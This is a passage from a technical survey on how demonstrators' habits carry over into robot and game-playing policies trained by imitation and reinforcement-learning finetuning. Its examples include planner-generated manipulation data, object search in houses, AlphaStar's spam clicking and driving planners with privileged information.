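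The policy found the target in 53.8% of runs in the same collection of scanned houses that the crowdworkers had searched. The next-best learned policy reached 49.0%. It belongs to a group of methods that the researchers describe as commonly trained on shortest paths, but the two systems differ in too many ways for this gap to show how much human demonstrations helped. On another benchmark, the full policy succeeded in 82.2% of runs. A version that predicted single movements from recent camera images succeeded in 35.4%, and a program that picked unexplored edges at random until it detected the target succeeded in 58.7%. The random program beat the single-movement version by 23 points without learning where to look, a margin close to the 27-point gap between human demonstrations and shortest paths in the original study.

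### Planners that search at random

In manipulation, a planner's random choices can be as hard to learn from as its hidden knowledge. *Should We Learn Contact-Rich Manipulation Policies from Sampling-Based Planners?* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) examines tasks that are difficult to teleoperate because the robot touches the object with whole arms or several fingers. In one task, two arms rotate a 60-centimeter-wide cylinder by 180 degrees. The arms reach their joint limits along the way, so they have to let go and regrip.

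A common method for such problems grows a random tree of possible movements:

1. Start a tree with one node, the current position of the arms and the cylinder.
2. With a fixed probability, pick an existing node at random and add a version of it with a new, randomly chosen hold.
3. Otherwise, pick a random position for the cylinder and find the nearest node in the tree. Compute the arm movement that brings the cylinder closer to that position, and add the result as a new node.
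4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the cylinder reaches its goal, then return the path through the tree from start to goal.

The planner finds a path by searching toward random positions, so the path it returns meanders. The policy's input doesn't include those positions, so nothing in that input explains many of the turns.

The researchers compared this with a greedy planner, which uses the same calculation but always aims at the goal:

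1. Choose a random hold.
2. Compute the arm movement that brings the cylinder closer to its goal, and repeat until an arm reaches a joint limit.
3. Choose a new hold and continue until the cylinder reaches the goal.

To measure how consistent the demonstrations were, they used entropy on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$H = -\sum_{b=1}^{B} p_b \log_B p_b$$

Here $p_b$ is the share of cases in category $b$, and $B$ is the number of categories. The researchers divided the table into five-centimeter squares and sorted the cylinder's movement over the next six seconds into 16 directions. If the cylinder always leaves a square in the same direction, $H$ is 0. If it leaves in two directions equally often, $H$ is 0.25, and if all 16 are equally common, $H$ is 1. The researchers also calculated entropy for rotation, with three categories (clockwise, counterclockwise and none). The random tree had higher entropy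 than the greedy planner in most squares.

They also split each demonstration into 25 equal intervals and recorded whether the arms changed their hold in each. For the random tree, the entropy of this outcome stayed close to 1 most of the time, so it was hard to predict when the arms would change their hold. Some of the tree's demonstrations moved the cylinder away from its goal between one hold and the next.

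Zhu and colleagues then trained the same kind of diffusion policy on each planner's demonstrations and tested it from 100 random starting positions:

| Demonstrations | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tree | 44% | 63% | 88% | 84% |
| Greedy planner | 99% | 98% | 99% | 100% |

The policy learned more from 100 greedy demonstrations than from 5,000 generated by the random tree. The tree's demonstrations covered slightly more of the table, so a lack of coverage doesn't explain the difference. Consistency is a likely explanation, in line with Belkhale and colleagues' advice. But the greedy demonstrations were also more direct, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of consistency and directness.

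The policy trained on greedy demonstrations still occasionally switched between turning the cylinder clockwise and counterclockwise, so it took longer than necessary. Both directions lead to the goal, and the policy's memory of 0.3 seconds may be too short to keep it turning in one direction. On real robot arms, it succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts.

The greedy planner works poorly for turning a cube in a robot hand, because a direct path often runs into obstacles. For that task, the researchers used a planner with a fixed map of 24 standard orientations, three standard rotations between them, and a set of grasps computed in advance. The resulting policy reached 68% of arbitrary orientations in simulation and 15 of 24 on a real hand. It failed most often when the cube landed in a position absent from the demonstrations. The planner's consistency made the demonstrations easier to copy, but they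 gave the policy few examples of how to recover from a slip.

### Smoothing the planner's output

Engineers can also edit a planner's demonstrations before training. *Neural MP* (Dalal, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trained a robot arm to move around obstacles by copying a planner's solutions in a million simulated scenes. The planner's waypoints are often far apart, and training on them directly gave poor results, which the researchers attribute to large jumps between actions and the gaps these leave in the data. They fitted smooth curves through the waypoints, limited the speed and acceleration, and divided each path into 50 steps, with the joints moving at most 0.1 radians per step. They call this editing crucial, though they don't report a success rate without it. Part of the policy's smoothness therefore comes from the editing rather than the planner.

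This planner can also return entirely different routes for the same problem. Dalal and colleagues kept these inconsistent demonstrations and changed the loss. If half the demonstrations pass to the left of a box and half to the right, training with squared error pushes the policy toward a command between the two, which sends the arm toward the box. A loss based on a mixture of bell curves can represent both routes, and it raised success by 7 percentage points over squared error and by 12 over absolute error. The system also generates 100 paths before moving the real arm and picks one with the fewest predicted collisions, which raised success from 67% to 96%.

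This policy's success rate fell from 94% with two steps of history to 15% with 16, while longer training clips raised success in SPOC. The researchers point out that the arm's sensors show most of the scene at once. The policy therefore has little to remember, whereas a robot searching a house has to remember where it has been.

### Generated demonstrations in 2026

The choice is no longer just between people and planners. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoDemo*, finetuned π0.5 on demonstrations from eight sources. The tasks were putting a banana in a bowl, stacking cubes and inserting two shapes of peg. Every source supplied 3,000 demonstrations except the human operators, who recorded 20 per task. The table gives averages over the four tasks for five of the sources, and the mean time of successful runs on the banana task in simulation:

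| Source of demonstrations | Success, simulation | Success, real robot | Banana time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 human demonstrations | 2% | 0% | too few successes |
| Scripted planner | 3% | 16% | too few successes |
| Human demonstrations adapted to new scenes | 39% | 24% | 21.5 s |
| RL, no reward for variety | 40% | 39% | 8.4 s |
| RL, rewarded for variety (DiscoDemo) | 62% | 78% | 9.3 s |

To adapt a human demonstration, a program cuts it into segments and shifts each one to match the object's new position. On average, each of the 20 originals supplied about 150 of the 3,000 adapted demonstrations, so one operator's odd movement can turn up in a large part of the dataset. Park and colleagues believe the policies inherited such movements. On the banana task, for example, the policy can take a detour around the banana before grasping it. The longer times fit this explanation. The RL generators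 worked under joint speed limits taken from the human operators' recordings, so their demonstrations weren't shorter simply because the robot could move faster. But the researchers don't compare the length of the detour in the demonstrations with the length of the policy's detour, so the results don't give a retention ratio.

The scripted planner follows a fixed series of waypoints, and this policy learned poorly from its demonstrations. The researchers suggest that commanding individual joints makes planned paths more sensitive to small copying errors. Demonstrations that stay close to one path also contain few examples of returning to it. The RL generator without a reward for variety has a similar weakness because it tends to settle on one direct solution. Adding demonstrations of recovering from errors substantially improved the policy trained on the generator's data.

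DiscoDemo's generator learns to finish the task from points near the end of successful human demonstrations, then from progressively earlier points. It receives a few random numbers at the start of each attempt and gets an extra reward if different numbers lead to different movements, but only when the attempt succeeds.

The benefit of variety seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that consistent demonstrations are easier to learn. One difference is that the random tree can change direction repeatedly within a demonstration, whereas DiscoDemo keeps the same random numbers throughout each one. The policy also carries out 15 commands before it chooses again, which helps it follow one solution for at least three quarters of a second. However, the policy's average success across the tasks peaked at a moderate reward for variety and fell when the reward was larger.

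RL generators can also have undesirable habits, such as bumping into the table or forcing a peg. The researchers discarded successful demonstrations with too much unwanted contact or force. Without a penalty for such contact during training, only 31% of the successful banana demonstrations and 24% of those for one of the pegs passed this filter. With the penalty, 50% and 46% passed.

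## Whether reinforcement learning removes inherited habits

In theory, RL finetuning removes habits that lower the reward and leaves the rest alone. Testing this requires measuring the same behavior in the demonstrations, the cloned policy and the finetuned policy, and few experiments do that. Many report only success rates, which can show that the choice of demonstrator still matters after finetuning, but not which habits survived.

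### Three demonstrators, one reward

For *PIRLNav*, Ramrakhya and colleagues returned to the object-search task with a newer collection of scanned houses and six kinds of object. Crowdworkers spent about 2,378 hours recording 77,000 demonstrations. A planner that had the map produced a second set, made up of shortest paths. A frontier-exploration program produced the third. It explores as much of the house as it can, building a map as it goes, and when it detects the target, it takes the shortest route there. Like a person, this program has to search, but it searches the same way whether the target is a bed or a plant.

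The researchers cloned a policy from each source, using about 12 million steps of demonstrations each time, and tested it in unfamiliar houses:

| Demonstrator | Demonstrations | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 77,000 | 64.1% | 27.1% |
| Frontier exploration | 70,000 | 44.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest-path planner | 240,000 | 6.4% | 5.0% |

Unlike the shortest-path policy, the frontier policy had examples of searching to copy, but it still fell well short of the human-trained one. The researchers tried up to 150,000 frontier demonstrations, but success stopped improving at about 70,000, so more data didn't close the gap. They suggest that people search in ways that suit the target. However, their earlier study found almost no change when some of the workers' targets were in arbitrary places, so the advantage may come from something else in how people search.

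Next, they finetuned the policies with a reward for success alone. The best human-trained policy rose from 64.1% to 70.4%, and the ranking of the three sources did not change. But the human-trained policy had started ahead, so this comparison doesn't show whether it was better suited to finetuning.

To make the starting points equal, the researchers began finetuning from earlier cloning checkpoints of the human-trained and frontier policies. All three policies then succeeded in about 48% of a sample of training episodes, the best the shortest-path policy could do. Before finetuning, the frontier policy did slightly better than the human-trained one in unfamiliar houses. After finetuning, success there was 66.1% for the human-trained policy, 51.3% for the frontier policy and 43.6% for the shortest-path policy.

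The shortest-path policy did improve a great deal in its training houses. It had probably memorized much of their layout, since it succeeded there nearly half the time without a map. A robot doesn't need to search a house whose layout it has memorized, so the policy could improve through finetuning in the same houses without learning to search.

The researchers also compared the policies on two sets of episodes chosen to disadvantage the human-trained one. The first set combined episodes that the shortest-path clone passed and the human-trained clone failed with episodes that both failed. The second set was selected the same way, using the frontier clone. The human-trained clone therefore scored 0% on both sets before finetuning. After finetuning, it succeeded in 57.2% of episodes in each set, compared with 34.8% for the shortest-path policy on the first and 43.0% for the frontier policy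 on the second.

As written, both rules select exactly the episodes that the human-trained clone failed, which would explain why the human-trained policy's score is identical on the two sets. The rise from zero is also partly an artifact, because a policy that fails an episode once may pass it on a second attempt without further training. The comparison with the other two policies is more reliable, since the selection put the human-trained policy at a disadvantage and it still outperformed them.

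These results show that demonstrations have a lasting effect on performance, but they don't show directly that any habit lasted, because the researchers didn't count peeks, panoramic turns or other behaviors after finetuning. Part of the effect may not involve habits. Finetuning left the layers that process images unchanged, so they kept whatever they had learned from one demonstrator's views of the houses.

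Dividing the published average SPL by the success rate gives the average score of a successful run, a rough measure of style that is higher when routes are more direct. For a policy cloned from 20,000 human demonstrations, this score was 40% before finetuning and 45% afterwards, so successful routes became only slightly more direct.

A simpler version of the method raised the score to 53%, but its success rate rose only from 52.0% to 53.6%, compared with 61.9% for the full method. It began with an untrained critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, and the critic's poor estimates damaged the policy early on. Its successful routes may look direct mainly because it failed the episodes that needed a long search. Another version added a penalty for departing from the cloned policy and gradually reduced it. Its successful runs scored 48%, so there is no sign that the fading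 penalty preserved roundabout routes.

The researchers also labeled 592 failed runs of their best policy by hand. Only 4% involved circling back to the same place, and 2% came from other failures of exploration. Aimless wandering therefore rarely caused failure, but the labels don't cover successful runs, where harmless habits would be easiest to find.

### How tightly finetuning holds the policy

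*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared the speed of the demonstrations, the cloned policy and the finetuned policy. One task was to plug an Ethernet cable into a recessed port. The cloned policy often approached the port, backed off slightly, readjusted and tried again, sometimes several times. The finetuned policy approached and inserted the connector in one fluid motion. Half of its insertions were faster than the fastest teleoperated demonstration.

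It also learned to keep pressing when the first attempt failed and to wiggle the connector slightly until it slipped in, which no demonstrator had shown it.

Some of the clone's probing may have come from imperfect copying rather than from the demonstrations. Xu and colleagues don't count how often the operators probed, and the clone was slower than the operators. The experiment shows that RL can remove a slow style from a cloned policy, whatever its source.

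Their method leaves the large cloned model unchanged and trains a small policy to edit the actions it proposes. The small policy gets a reward of 1 when an operator judges the insertion successful, and discounting makes a quick success worth more than a slow one. It also receives a penalty that grows with the squared distance between its actions and the proposed ones. The researchers hid the proposals in half of the training examples so that the small policy wouldn't simply copy them.

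The comparison method, DSRL, constrains the policy more tightly. The cloned model turns random noise into actions, and DSRL only learns which noise to feed it, so the robot can only take actions the clone could already produce. DSRL succeeded about as often on the Ethernet task but gained much less speed. Retraining the clone on operators' corrections gave a similar result, because a policy that imitates people is limited to roughly their speed.

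This fits the theory that a stronger penalty for departing from the cloned policy protects its habits. But removing the penalty altogether did more damage than removing any other part of Xu and colleagues' method. Without it, the small policy had to explore the full range of possible actions with only the critic to guide it. A moderate penalty can therefore help remove a habit by keeping the robot competent enough to earn rewards while it tries alternatives.

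Engineers sometimes keep a policy close to its demonstrations during reinforcement learning to preserve the original style. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) describes finetuning a walking humanoid for slippery and uneven ground. The method adjusts the balance between exploring and imitating expert demonstrations during training, so that the robot adapts while keeping the gait it has already learned.

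Other robots have learned new strategies while still using the cloned policy. *Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* (2026) trains a module in simulation that adds corrections to a cloned policy's actions. On a real robot, the combined system nudged a cube into a better orientation before grasping it and kept pressing on a drawer until it closed. Neither behavior was in the demonstrations. The paper takes these examples from successful runs and doesn't report how common the behaviors were, so the examples show what RL can add but not how much of the old style it replaced.

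### Unlearning a slow tempo

A reward for speed may take a long time to make a policy faster. In *SpeedAug*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2025) cloned policies from the single expert's demonstrations in Mandlekar and colleagues' collection, then finetuned them with a discounted reward for success. On the task of placing a nut on a rod, ordinary finetuning needed 19 million simulated steps to produce a policy twice as fast as the clone with a 97% success rate. Making it 2.5 times as fast took 46 million. At 20 steps a second, the rate of the team's real robot, 19 million steps would take 11 days of continuous running.

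The discount favored faster runs from the start, but the clone's actions were nearly all slow, so finetuning could speed up the policy only after random variation produced a faster movement that also worked.

Nam and colleagues solved this by changing what the policy learned before finetuning. They sped up short stretches of the demonstrations by random factors, so the cloned policy acted at many speeds, then used RL to select among them. On the nut task, this cut the training needed to 9.3 million steps for the first target and 16 million for the second.

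The difference was clearer on a real robot that picked up blocks and put them in a box. A policy cloned at the demonstrations' original speed made 11.4 successful placements a minute before any finetuning. The policy cloned at varied speeds made 20.8 after 16 minutes of practice. Ordinary finetuning from the original demonstrations brought only small gains in that time. The simulations suggest that ordinary finetuning would eventually have removed the slow tempo, but a developer who stopped after 16 minutes might conclude that RL can't remove it.

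Even when RL worked, it didn't remove all of the slowness. The finetuned robot lifted and carried blocks quickly but still approached them carefully, where rushing would have spoiled the grasp. In this case, rewarding quick success kept the useful caution but removed the operator's generally slow pace. Simply speeding up every demonstration can't separate the two. When policies were cloned from demonstrations sped up by a fixed factor, they learned winding paths during finetuning to make up for moving too fast.

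Xu and colleagues needed only 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data per task, but they made the problem easier by using RL only for the hardest part of each task, which usually lasted 5 to 20 seconds. They also let a person correct the robot during training.

*SpeedTuning* (2026) describes a more limited use of RL, in which a separate policy learns only how fast to run a cloned policy. This can shorten a pause or move the arm through a detour faster, but the cloned policy still determines the route. Nam and colleagues found that freezing the cloned policy puts a hard limit on how much this method can improve it. A shorter completion time therefore doesn't show that the path has changed, so an engineer who cares about both has to measure them separately.

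### What the reward leaves out

Finetuning for success can make a robot's movements less smooth. *SmoothVLA* (2026) compares two versions of OpenVLA, a robot model that takes images and instructions, on simulated household tasks. One was trained by imitation and the other was finetuned with a reward for success. Average jerk was 0.374 meters per second cubed in the imitating version and 0.402 in the finetuned one, about 7% higher. It rose in all four groups of tasks, by between 4% and 11%, and most in the longest tasks.

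The reward did not distinguish smooth successes from jittery ones, and random exploration adds jitter. The finetuned policy's movements therefore stayed as rough as before or became slightly rougher.

One remedy is to reward smoothness. According to *GROOVE* (2026), *SmoothVLA* does this by combining task success and a penalty for jerk in a single reward. But this penalty would probably also discourage useful sudden movements, such as the wiggle that helped Xu and colleagues' robot seat the connector.

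How smoothly the robot moves also depends on which part of the policy RL adjusts. *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026) compares two RL methods on a real robot that places an orange. Po-Dec adds a correction directly to each of the cloned policy's actions, while ZPRL alters a compressed representation inside the policy, which the policy turns into actions. Over 20 runs with each method, the average speeds were similar, but acceleration was 1.8 meters per second squared with Po-Dec and 0.9 with ZPRL. Jerk was 47% lower with ZPRL. The researchers didn't take the same measurements before finetuning, so Po-Dec may have added roughness, ZPRL may have removed some, or both may have happened.

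Inherited roughness can also make finetuning harder. *OmniTacTune* (2026) compares the smoothness of object motion when people move objects by hand and by teleoperation. The hand demonstrations scored −2.9 and the teleoperated ones −7.3, where values closer to zero are smoother. Policies trained on these demonstrations scored −2.7 and −9.5, respectively. The gap grew by a factor of about 1.5 (the retention ratio), so cloning exaggerated the roughness of teleoperation. According to the paper, this roughness makes contact with objects unstable, which makes it harder for RL to refine the policy using touch.

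### AlphaStar's useless clicks

The best-known argument about a habit surviving RL concerns StarCraft II, a game in which players build up an economy and an army and command them in real time. Good players issue several commands a second, but many of these commands have no effect, such as a repeat of a move order that a unit is already following. Players call this spam clicking.

DeepMind (2019) trained its StarCraft program, AlphaStar, to imitate recorded human games, then improved it with RL in games against other versions of itself. An early version beat two professional players in all ten official games. Viewers noticed that it sometimes acted faster than any human could. The discussion *Did AlphaStar just click faster* cites five-second bursts at rates above 1,000 actions a minute.

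Aleksi Pietikäinen, a commentator outside DeepMind, suggested that AlphaStar had picked up spam clicking from human games and that self-play hadn't removed it, according to a summary in Boing Boing. In his account, the useless clicks would have crowded out useful ones under a strict limit on actions, so DeepMind had to relax the limit, and AlphaStar then used the extra actions for bursts of superhuman speed in battle.

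DeepMind's team partly confirmed the first step in a public question session after the games. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, said the agents often behaved in a "spammy" way because they had learned by imitation. His examples were repeated move commands, needless orders to workers and flicking the camera about early in the game. He said the limits were 600 actions a minute over any five seconds, falling to 300 over a full minute. The team had taken these values from human statistics, he said, but he didn't say that spam clicking had forced them to raise the limits.

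The rest of the argument is conjecture. In Boing Boing's *Looks like the Deepmind Starcraft AI relied on superhuman speed after all*, a reader pointed out that Pietikäinen himself called it speculation and hadn't checked it against the game recordings that DeepMind had released. Others objected that DeepMind could easily have removed the habit by deleting ineffective clicks from the human games or by giving the agent a tiny penalty for each click. This suggests that the habit needn't have been permanent, but it isn't evidence that DeepMind tried either remedy.

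A participant in *Did AlphaStar just click faster* raised another possibility, that self-play had turned useless clicks into useful ones. If so, AlphaStar still inherited its fast clicking from people, but its fast play in battle was no longer spam.

The training method gave harmless clicks a good chance of surviving. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version of AlphaStar, trained for 44 days. Its reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no discount, so wasted time didn't reduce the reward unless it affected the result. Throughout RL, it was also penalized for acting differently from the policy cloned from human games. By the odds formula, a habit that doesn't affect the reward keeps its share under such a penalty, however long training lasts.

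The team had good reason to keep the penalty, because it made agents stronger in a simplified version of the training. Agents that started from the cloned policy reached a strength rating of 1,400 with the penalty and 1,020 without it. The penalty kept them trying a wide range of human strategies that they would otherwise have been unlikely to rediscover.

The later version still clicked much less wastefully than people. Vinyals and colleagues report its total actions per minute in online games, and the published paper gives the number that StarCraft II counts as effective. The difference between them gives a rough measure of wasted actions for each of the game's three factions:

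| Faction | AlphaStar, total | AlphaStar, effective | AlphaStar, wasted | Humans, total | Humans, effective | Humans, wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 183 | 9% | 260 | 174 | 33% |
| Protoss | 205 | 187 | 9% | 234 | 165 | 29% |
| Zerg | 259 | 211 | 19% | 317 | 205 | 35% |

AlphaStar may have inherited its wasted actions from people, but the share of its actions that were wasted was only a quarter to a half of the human share. The comparison doesn't show whether RL caused this difference, because it doesn't include the cloned policy before self-play, which may already have wasted fewer clicks than people did. AlphaStar also selected units and gave them an order in a single action, while a person has to select the units first, so the two had different opportunities to waste clicks.

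The later version could perform at most 22 "non-duplicate" actions in any five seconds. This limit may have discouraged some spam, since a useless action could take the place of a useful one, but exact repeats, the most obvious kind of spam, didn't count toward it.

The team also tested how AlphaStar's rating depended on its action limit. In the simplified training, halving the limit lowered the rating only from 1,540 to 1,536, while removing it lowered the rating to 1,392. This is evidence against the idea that the later version needed a generous limit to make room for useless clicks. It is weaker evidence about the version that played the professionals, which had looser limits and could act without moving a camera around the map.

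## What the demonstrator saw and what the policy senses

As AlphaStar's freedom from the camera shows, a policy may not see a task the way its demonstrators did, and a habit that suits their view may not suit its own. There are four possible mismatches, and some experiments involve more than one:

- The demonstrator sees more than the policy, for example because a planner knows about a car behind a truck.
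- The demonstrator sees less than the policy, or sees it later, for example on a delayed video feed.
- The sensors that make the recordings are biased, so a joint at 30 degrees goes into the log as 34.
- The sensors on the deployed robot err, although the recordings were accurate.

### A planner with thin safety margins

Nguyen and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator, to study demonstrators that have more information than the student policy. They started with PDM-Lite, a planner that brakes when it forecasts a collision from the exact positions and speeds of other road users. The student policy has cameras and lidar, which measures distance with a laser, and has to estimate other vehicles' speeds.

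Because the planner knows other cars' exact speeds, it can drive safely with very little margin. Suppose it needs 3.5 seconds to turn left across a lane where another car is 40 meters away. If the car is approaching at 10 meters per second, it arrives after 4 seconds, so the planner goes. At 12 meters per second, it arrives after 3.3 seconds, so the planner waits. If both speeds are equally common and the student can't tell them apart, it learns to go half the time at either speed, by the same averaging that produces the imitation gap. In half of the student's turns, the other car then arrives before the student has cleared the lane, even though every turn in the demonstrations was safe.

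The researchers changed the planner so that it relied less on such knowledge:

- It ignores vehicles and pedestrians outside the student's camera view, allowing for their size, the weather and the time of day.
- It stops only for traffic lights within the cameras' view.
- It drives no faster than the typical speed of nearby traffic, even if the limit is higher, because the student sees speed signs only now and then.
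- It brakes for visible hazards nearby, even if it doesn't predict a collision.
- It slows down at night and in heavy rain, when the student's perception is less reliable.
- When it turns across traffic, it treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are.

In the left-turn example, a large enough safety margin would make the planner wait at both speeds. Waiting adds a few seconds, but the student can copy it without sensing the speed.

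The researchers then recorded a new dataset of the same size on the same roads and retrained the same student. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor, which starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. The student's scores are averages over three training runs:

| Driver | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Student of the original planner | 22.5 ± 4.4 | 83.6 ± 0.3 |
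| Student of the revised planner | 34.1 ± 1.5 | 84.9 ± 0.5 |
| Original planner | 73 | 97.0 |
| Revised planner | 73 | 96.8 |

The student gained 11.5 points on Longest6 v2 and only 1.4 on Bench2Drive, but the change may have mattered as much on Bench2Drive, where the routes are much shorter. Routes are about 2 kilometers long on Longest6 v2 and about 150 meters on Bench2Drive. Suppose each infraction cuts the score by 30% and a car commits one per kilometer. Halving that rate raises the score from 49 to 70 on a 2-kilometer route, but it raises the average only from about 95.5 to 97.8 on the short routes, where most runs have no infractions anyway.

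The planner's score on Longest6 v2 stayed the same, but its driving changed. It completed 93% of the average route, down from 100%, so it must have lost fewer points to infractions. On Bench2Drive, it finished 96.6% of routes without an infraction, up from 92.3%. The student may have improved partly because the new planner drives more carefully, not only because the planner's actions are easier to predict from the student's sensors. The researchers made all the changes to the planner at once, so the scores don't show how much of the gain came from ignoring hidden road users and how much from wider margins.

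### Missing information about the route

The planner also had a detailed route, while the student had only one target point at a time. In the demonstrations, following the route usually meant driving toward the target, so the student could learn to head for the target and pay less attention to traffic. If the target was in the next lane, the student steered aggressively toward it even when something was in the way. Nguyen and colleagues saw this in clear weather and light traffic, which suggests poor visibility wasn't the cause.

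They addressed this from the student's side. They first removed a small network component that let the target point override the student's view of the scene, which raised the scores to 40.7 on Longest6 v2 and 87.3 on Bench2Drive. They then gave the student the previous, current and next target points, which raised the scores to 42.1 and 89.3. The extra target points made a clear difference only on Bench2Drive, because the gain on Longest6 v2 is smaller than the variation between training runs.

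Steering toward the target had also helped by bringing the car back when it strayed from the route, which never happens in the demonstrations. Weakening the habit made most kinds of infraction rarer, but the car left its route more often.

Better sensors can also narrow the gap. With a larger dataset, a camera-only student scored 43 on Longest6 v2, and adding either lidar or radar raised the score to 52. The best version scored 62, 11 points below the planner.

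For tests on recordings of real driving, the researchers used their simulated data only to teach the student to recognize its surroundings. They left out the planner's driving because its style didn't match that of the human drivers in those recordings.

### Teachers that allow for the student

Nguyen and colleagues adjusted their planner by hand. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, made a teacher learn a similar adjustment. The teacher learns by reinforcement learning with full information, while a student with more limited sensors learns to copy it. The teacher maximizes

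$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_S$ is the student. The KL penalty discourages the teacher from entering situations where the student would act differently. Computing the student's actions normally requires rendering its camera images, which is slow, so a separate network predicts those actions from the teacher's information.

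In a simple maze, the teacher can tell the safe path from lava, but the student can't. A teacher trained without the penalty takes the shortcut through the maze, which the student can't follow safely. With the penalty, the teacher takes a longer route around the maze that the student can copy.

The penalty can also create habits that would look pointless given only the teacher's information. A drone teacher with exact information about obstacles doesn't need a camera, but it learned to fly with the camera facing forward so that the student could see the obstacles. A robot arm learned to open a drawer without blocking the camera's view. Messikommer and colleagues report that students trained this way succeeded considerably more often on every task tested.

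Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, offer a measure that helps explain why such teachers are easier to copy. It is the expected chance that the best guess about the expert's action is wrong, given everything the student has observed:

$$\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \max_a \Pr(\text{expert takes } a \mid \text{student's history})\right]$$

In the left-turn example, the student can predict the original planner's action no better than chance, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. If the planner instead waited at both speeds, $\varepsilon$ would be 0, even though the student still wouldn't know the other car's speed. A student therefore doesn't need to infer hidden facts that don't change the expert's action.

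Song and colleagues tested this on a simulated humanoid and a simulated dog learning to walk. They trained experts with full information under five levels of random motor noise, from 0.1 to 0.5. Students with limited observations then copied each expert in an environment with the noise fixed at 0.2. Some experts trained with more noise produced better students than the expert trained at 0.2, by a large margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. These experts' actions were also easier to predict from the students' observations. Training with more noise probably teaches an expert to avoid actions that work only from one exact position, so errors in a student's estimate of its position do less harm. The advantage disappeared when the students' environment had no motor noise.

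### Looking before choosing an arm

Human operators can also act on knowledge that a robot lacks. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer team placed a block outside a two-armed robot's initial view. The robot had to pick it up with the nearer hand and put it down elsewhere. Operators recorded demonstrations in three ways:

- In the room: the operator could see the block directly and reached with the nearer hand straight away.
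- Through the robot's view: the operator saw only what the robot saw but already knew where the block was, and again reached straight away.
- With a search: the operator had the robot lean over and look, found the block, and then chose a hand.

The team finetuned π0.5 on each set and ran 30 trials per policy:

| Demonstrations | Correct arm | Block picked up and placed |
|---|---|---|
| In the room | 50% | 33% |
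| Through the robot's view, block's position known | 53% | 40% |
| Through the robot's view, with a search | 100% | 60% |

When the demonstrations contained no search, the policies did no better than guessing. The two remote methods differed by 47 points in arm choice (95% confidence interval: 27 to 64 points), so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Restricting the operator's view wasn't enough by itself, because an operator who already knew the answer still acted on it.

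The result for the whole task is less certain, because the interval for the 20-point difference in success between the two remote methods runs from about −5 to 42 points. Searching doesn't seem to have improved the grasp. Assuming that only trials with the correct arm could succeed, the policies that hadn't learned to search succeeded in 67% and 75% of those trials, compared with 60% for the policy that had.

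Leaning over makes a demonstration longer, so a filter for slow or roundabout motion might remove it. But this policy chose the correct arm every time, so it must have used what it saw rather than just copying the movement.

### Operators who see less

Limiting the demonstrator's view can be useful even if the policy sees everything. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) had people use a SpaceMouse to steer a robot arm and insert the peg it was already holding into a matching hole. The operators watched video from cameras on the robot's wrist. For some demonstrations, software covered the hole's shape in the live video but not in the recordings, so a policy trained on those recordings could see the shape even though the operators couldn't.

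Depending on the shape, the operators took between 61 and 97 steps on average with a clear view, and between 74 and 194 when the hole was covered and they had to probe for the right position and angle. Policies trained on the probing demonstrations did better on every shape, including the shapes in the training data. A policy that has learned to go straight in has no learned way to recover when the peg misses. The researchers think probing also helped with small problems, such as changes in lighting and errors in the robot's movements.

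They also added random noise to the operators' video instead of covering the hole. Each policy trained on 400 demonstrations with a square and a star, and the researchers then tested it on those shapes and two new ones:

| Operator's video | Operator succeeded | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Noise up to 100 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
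| Noise up to 170 | 95% | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Noise up to 200 | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole covered | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

The recordings were clean at every noise level, so the noise could affect the policy only through the operator's behavior. Moderate noise produced much better policies than a clear view did. At the highest level, the operators often failed, and the benefit mostly disappeared. Those policies still did slightly better on new shapes, on average, than policies trained on clear-view demonstrations, but they did worse on the shapes from training.

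Zisselman and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. Their bound on the policy's loss in new tasks contains a term proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{I}{m}}$$

where $I$ measures how much information about the particular task the demonstrator acts on, and $m$ is the number of tasks in the training data. Halving $I$ reduces this term as much as doubling the number of tasks. A demonstrator who knows the hole is star-shaped makes movements that suit a star, while one who doesn't know has to use a method that works for many shapes. The bound also includes a cost for demonstrators who perform worse because they know less, which fits the poor results with very noisy video. It assumes a limited set of possible actions and a demonstrator who always acts the same way given the same history, so it doesn't strictly apply to people steering a robot arm.

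A second experiment tested whether the longer demonstrations helped only because they supplied more data. In a maze game, people who could see only their immediate surroundings took 52 steps on average, against 29 for people who could see the whole maze. The researchers trained one policy on 2,000 demonstrations from people with the restricted view and another on 4,600 from people with the full view, to match the total number of steps. The second policy still did well only in mazes it had trained on, so the way people moved through the maze mattered, not just the amount of data.

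These policies had memory, which the researchers consider essential for copying exploration.

### Operators who see late

A delayed view usually produces less useful habits, such as waiting for the video to catch up. Waiting doesn't help in tasks like balancing a ball with a humanoid robot. When the total delay rose from about 50 to 200 milliseconds in *ExtremControl*, the average balancing time fell from 7.3 seconds to 1.5.

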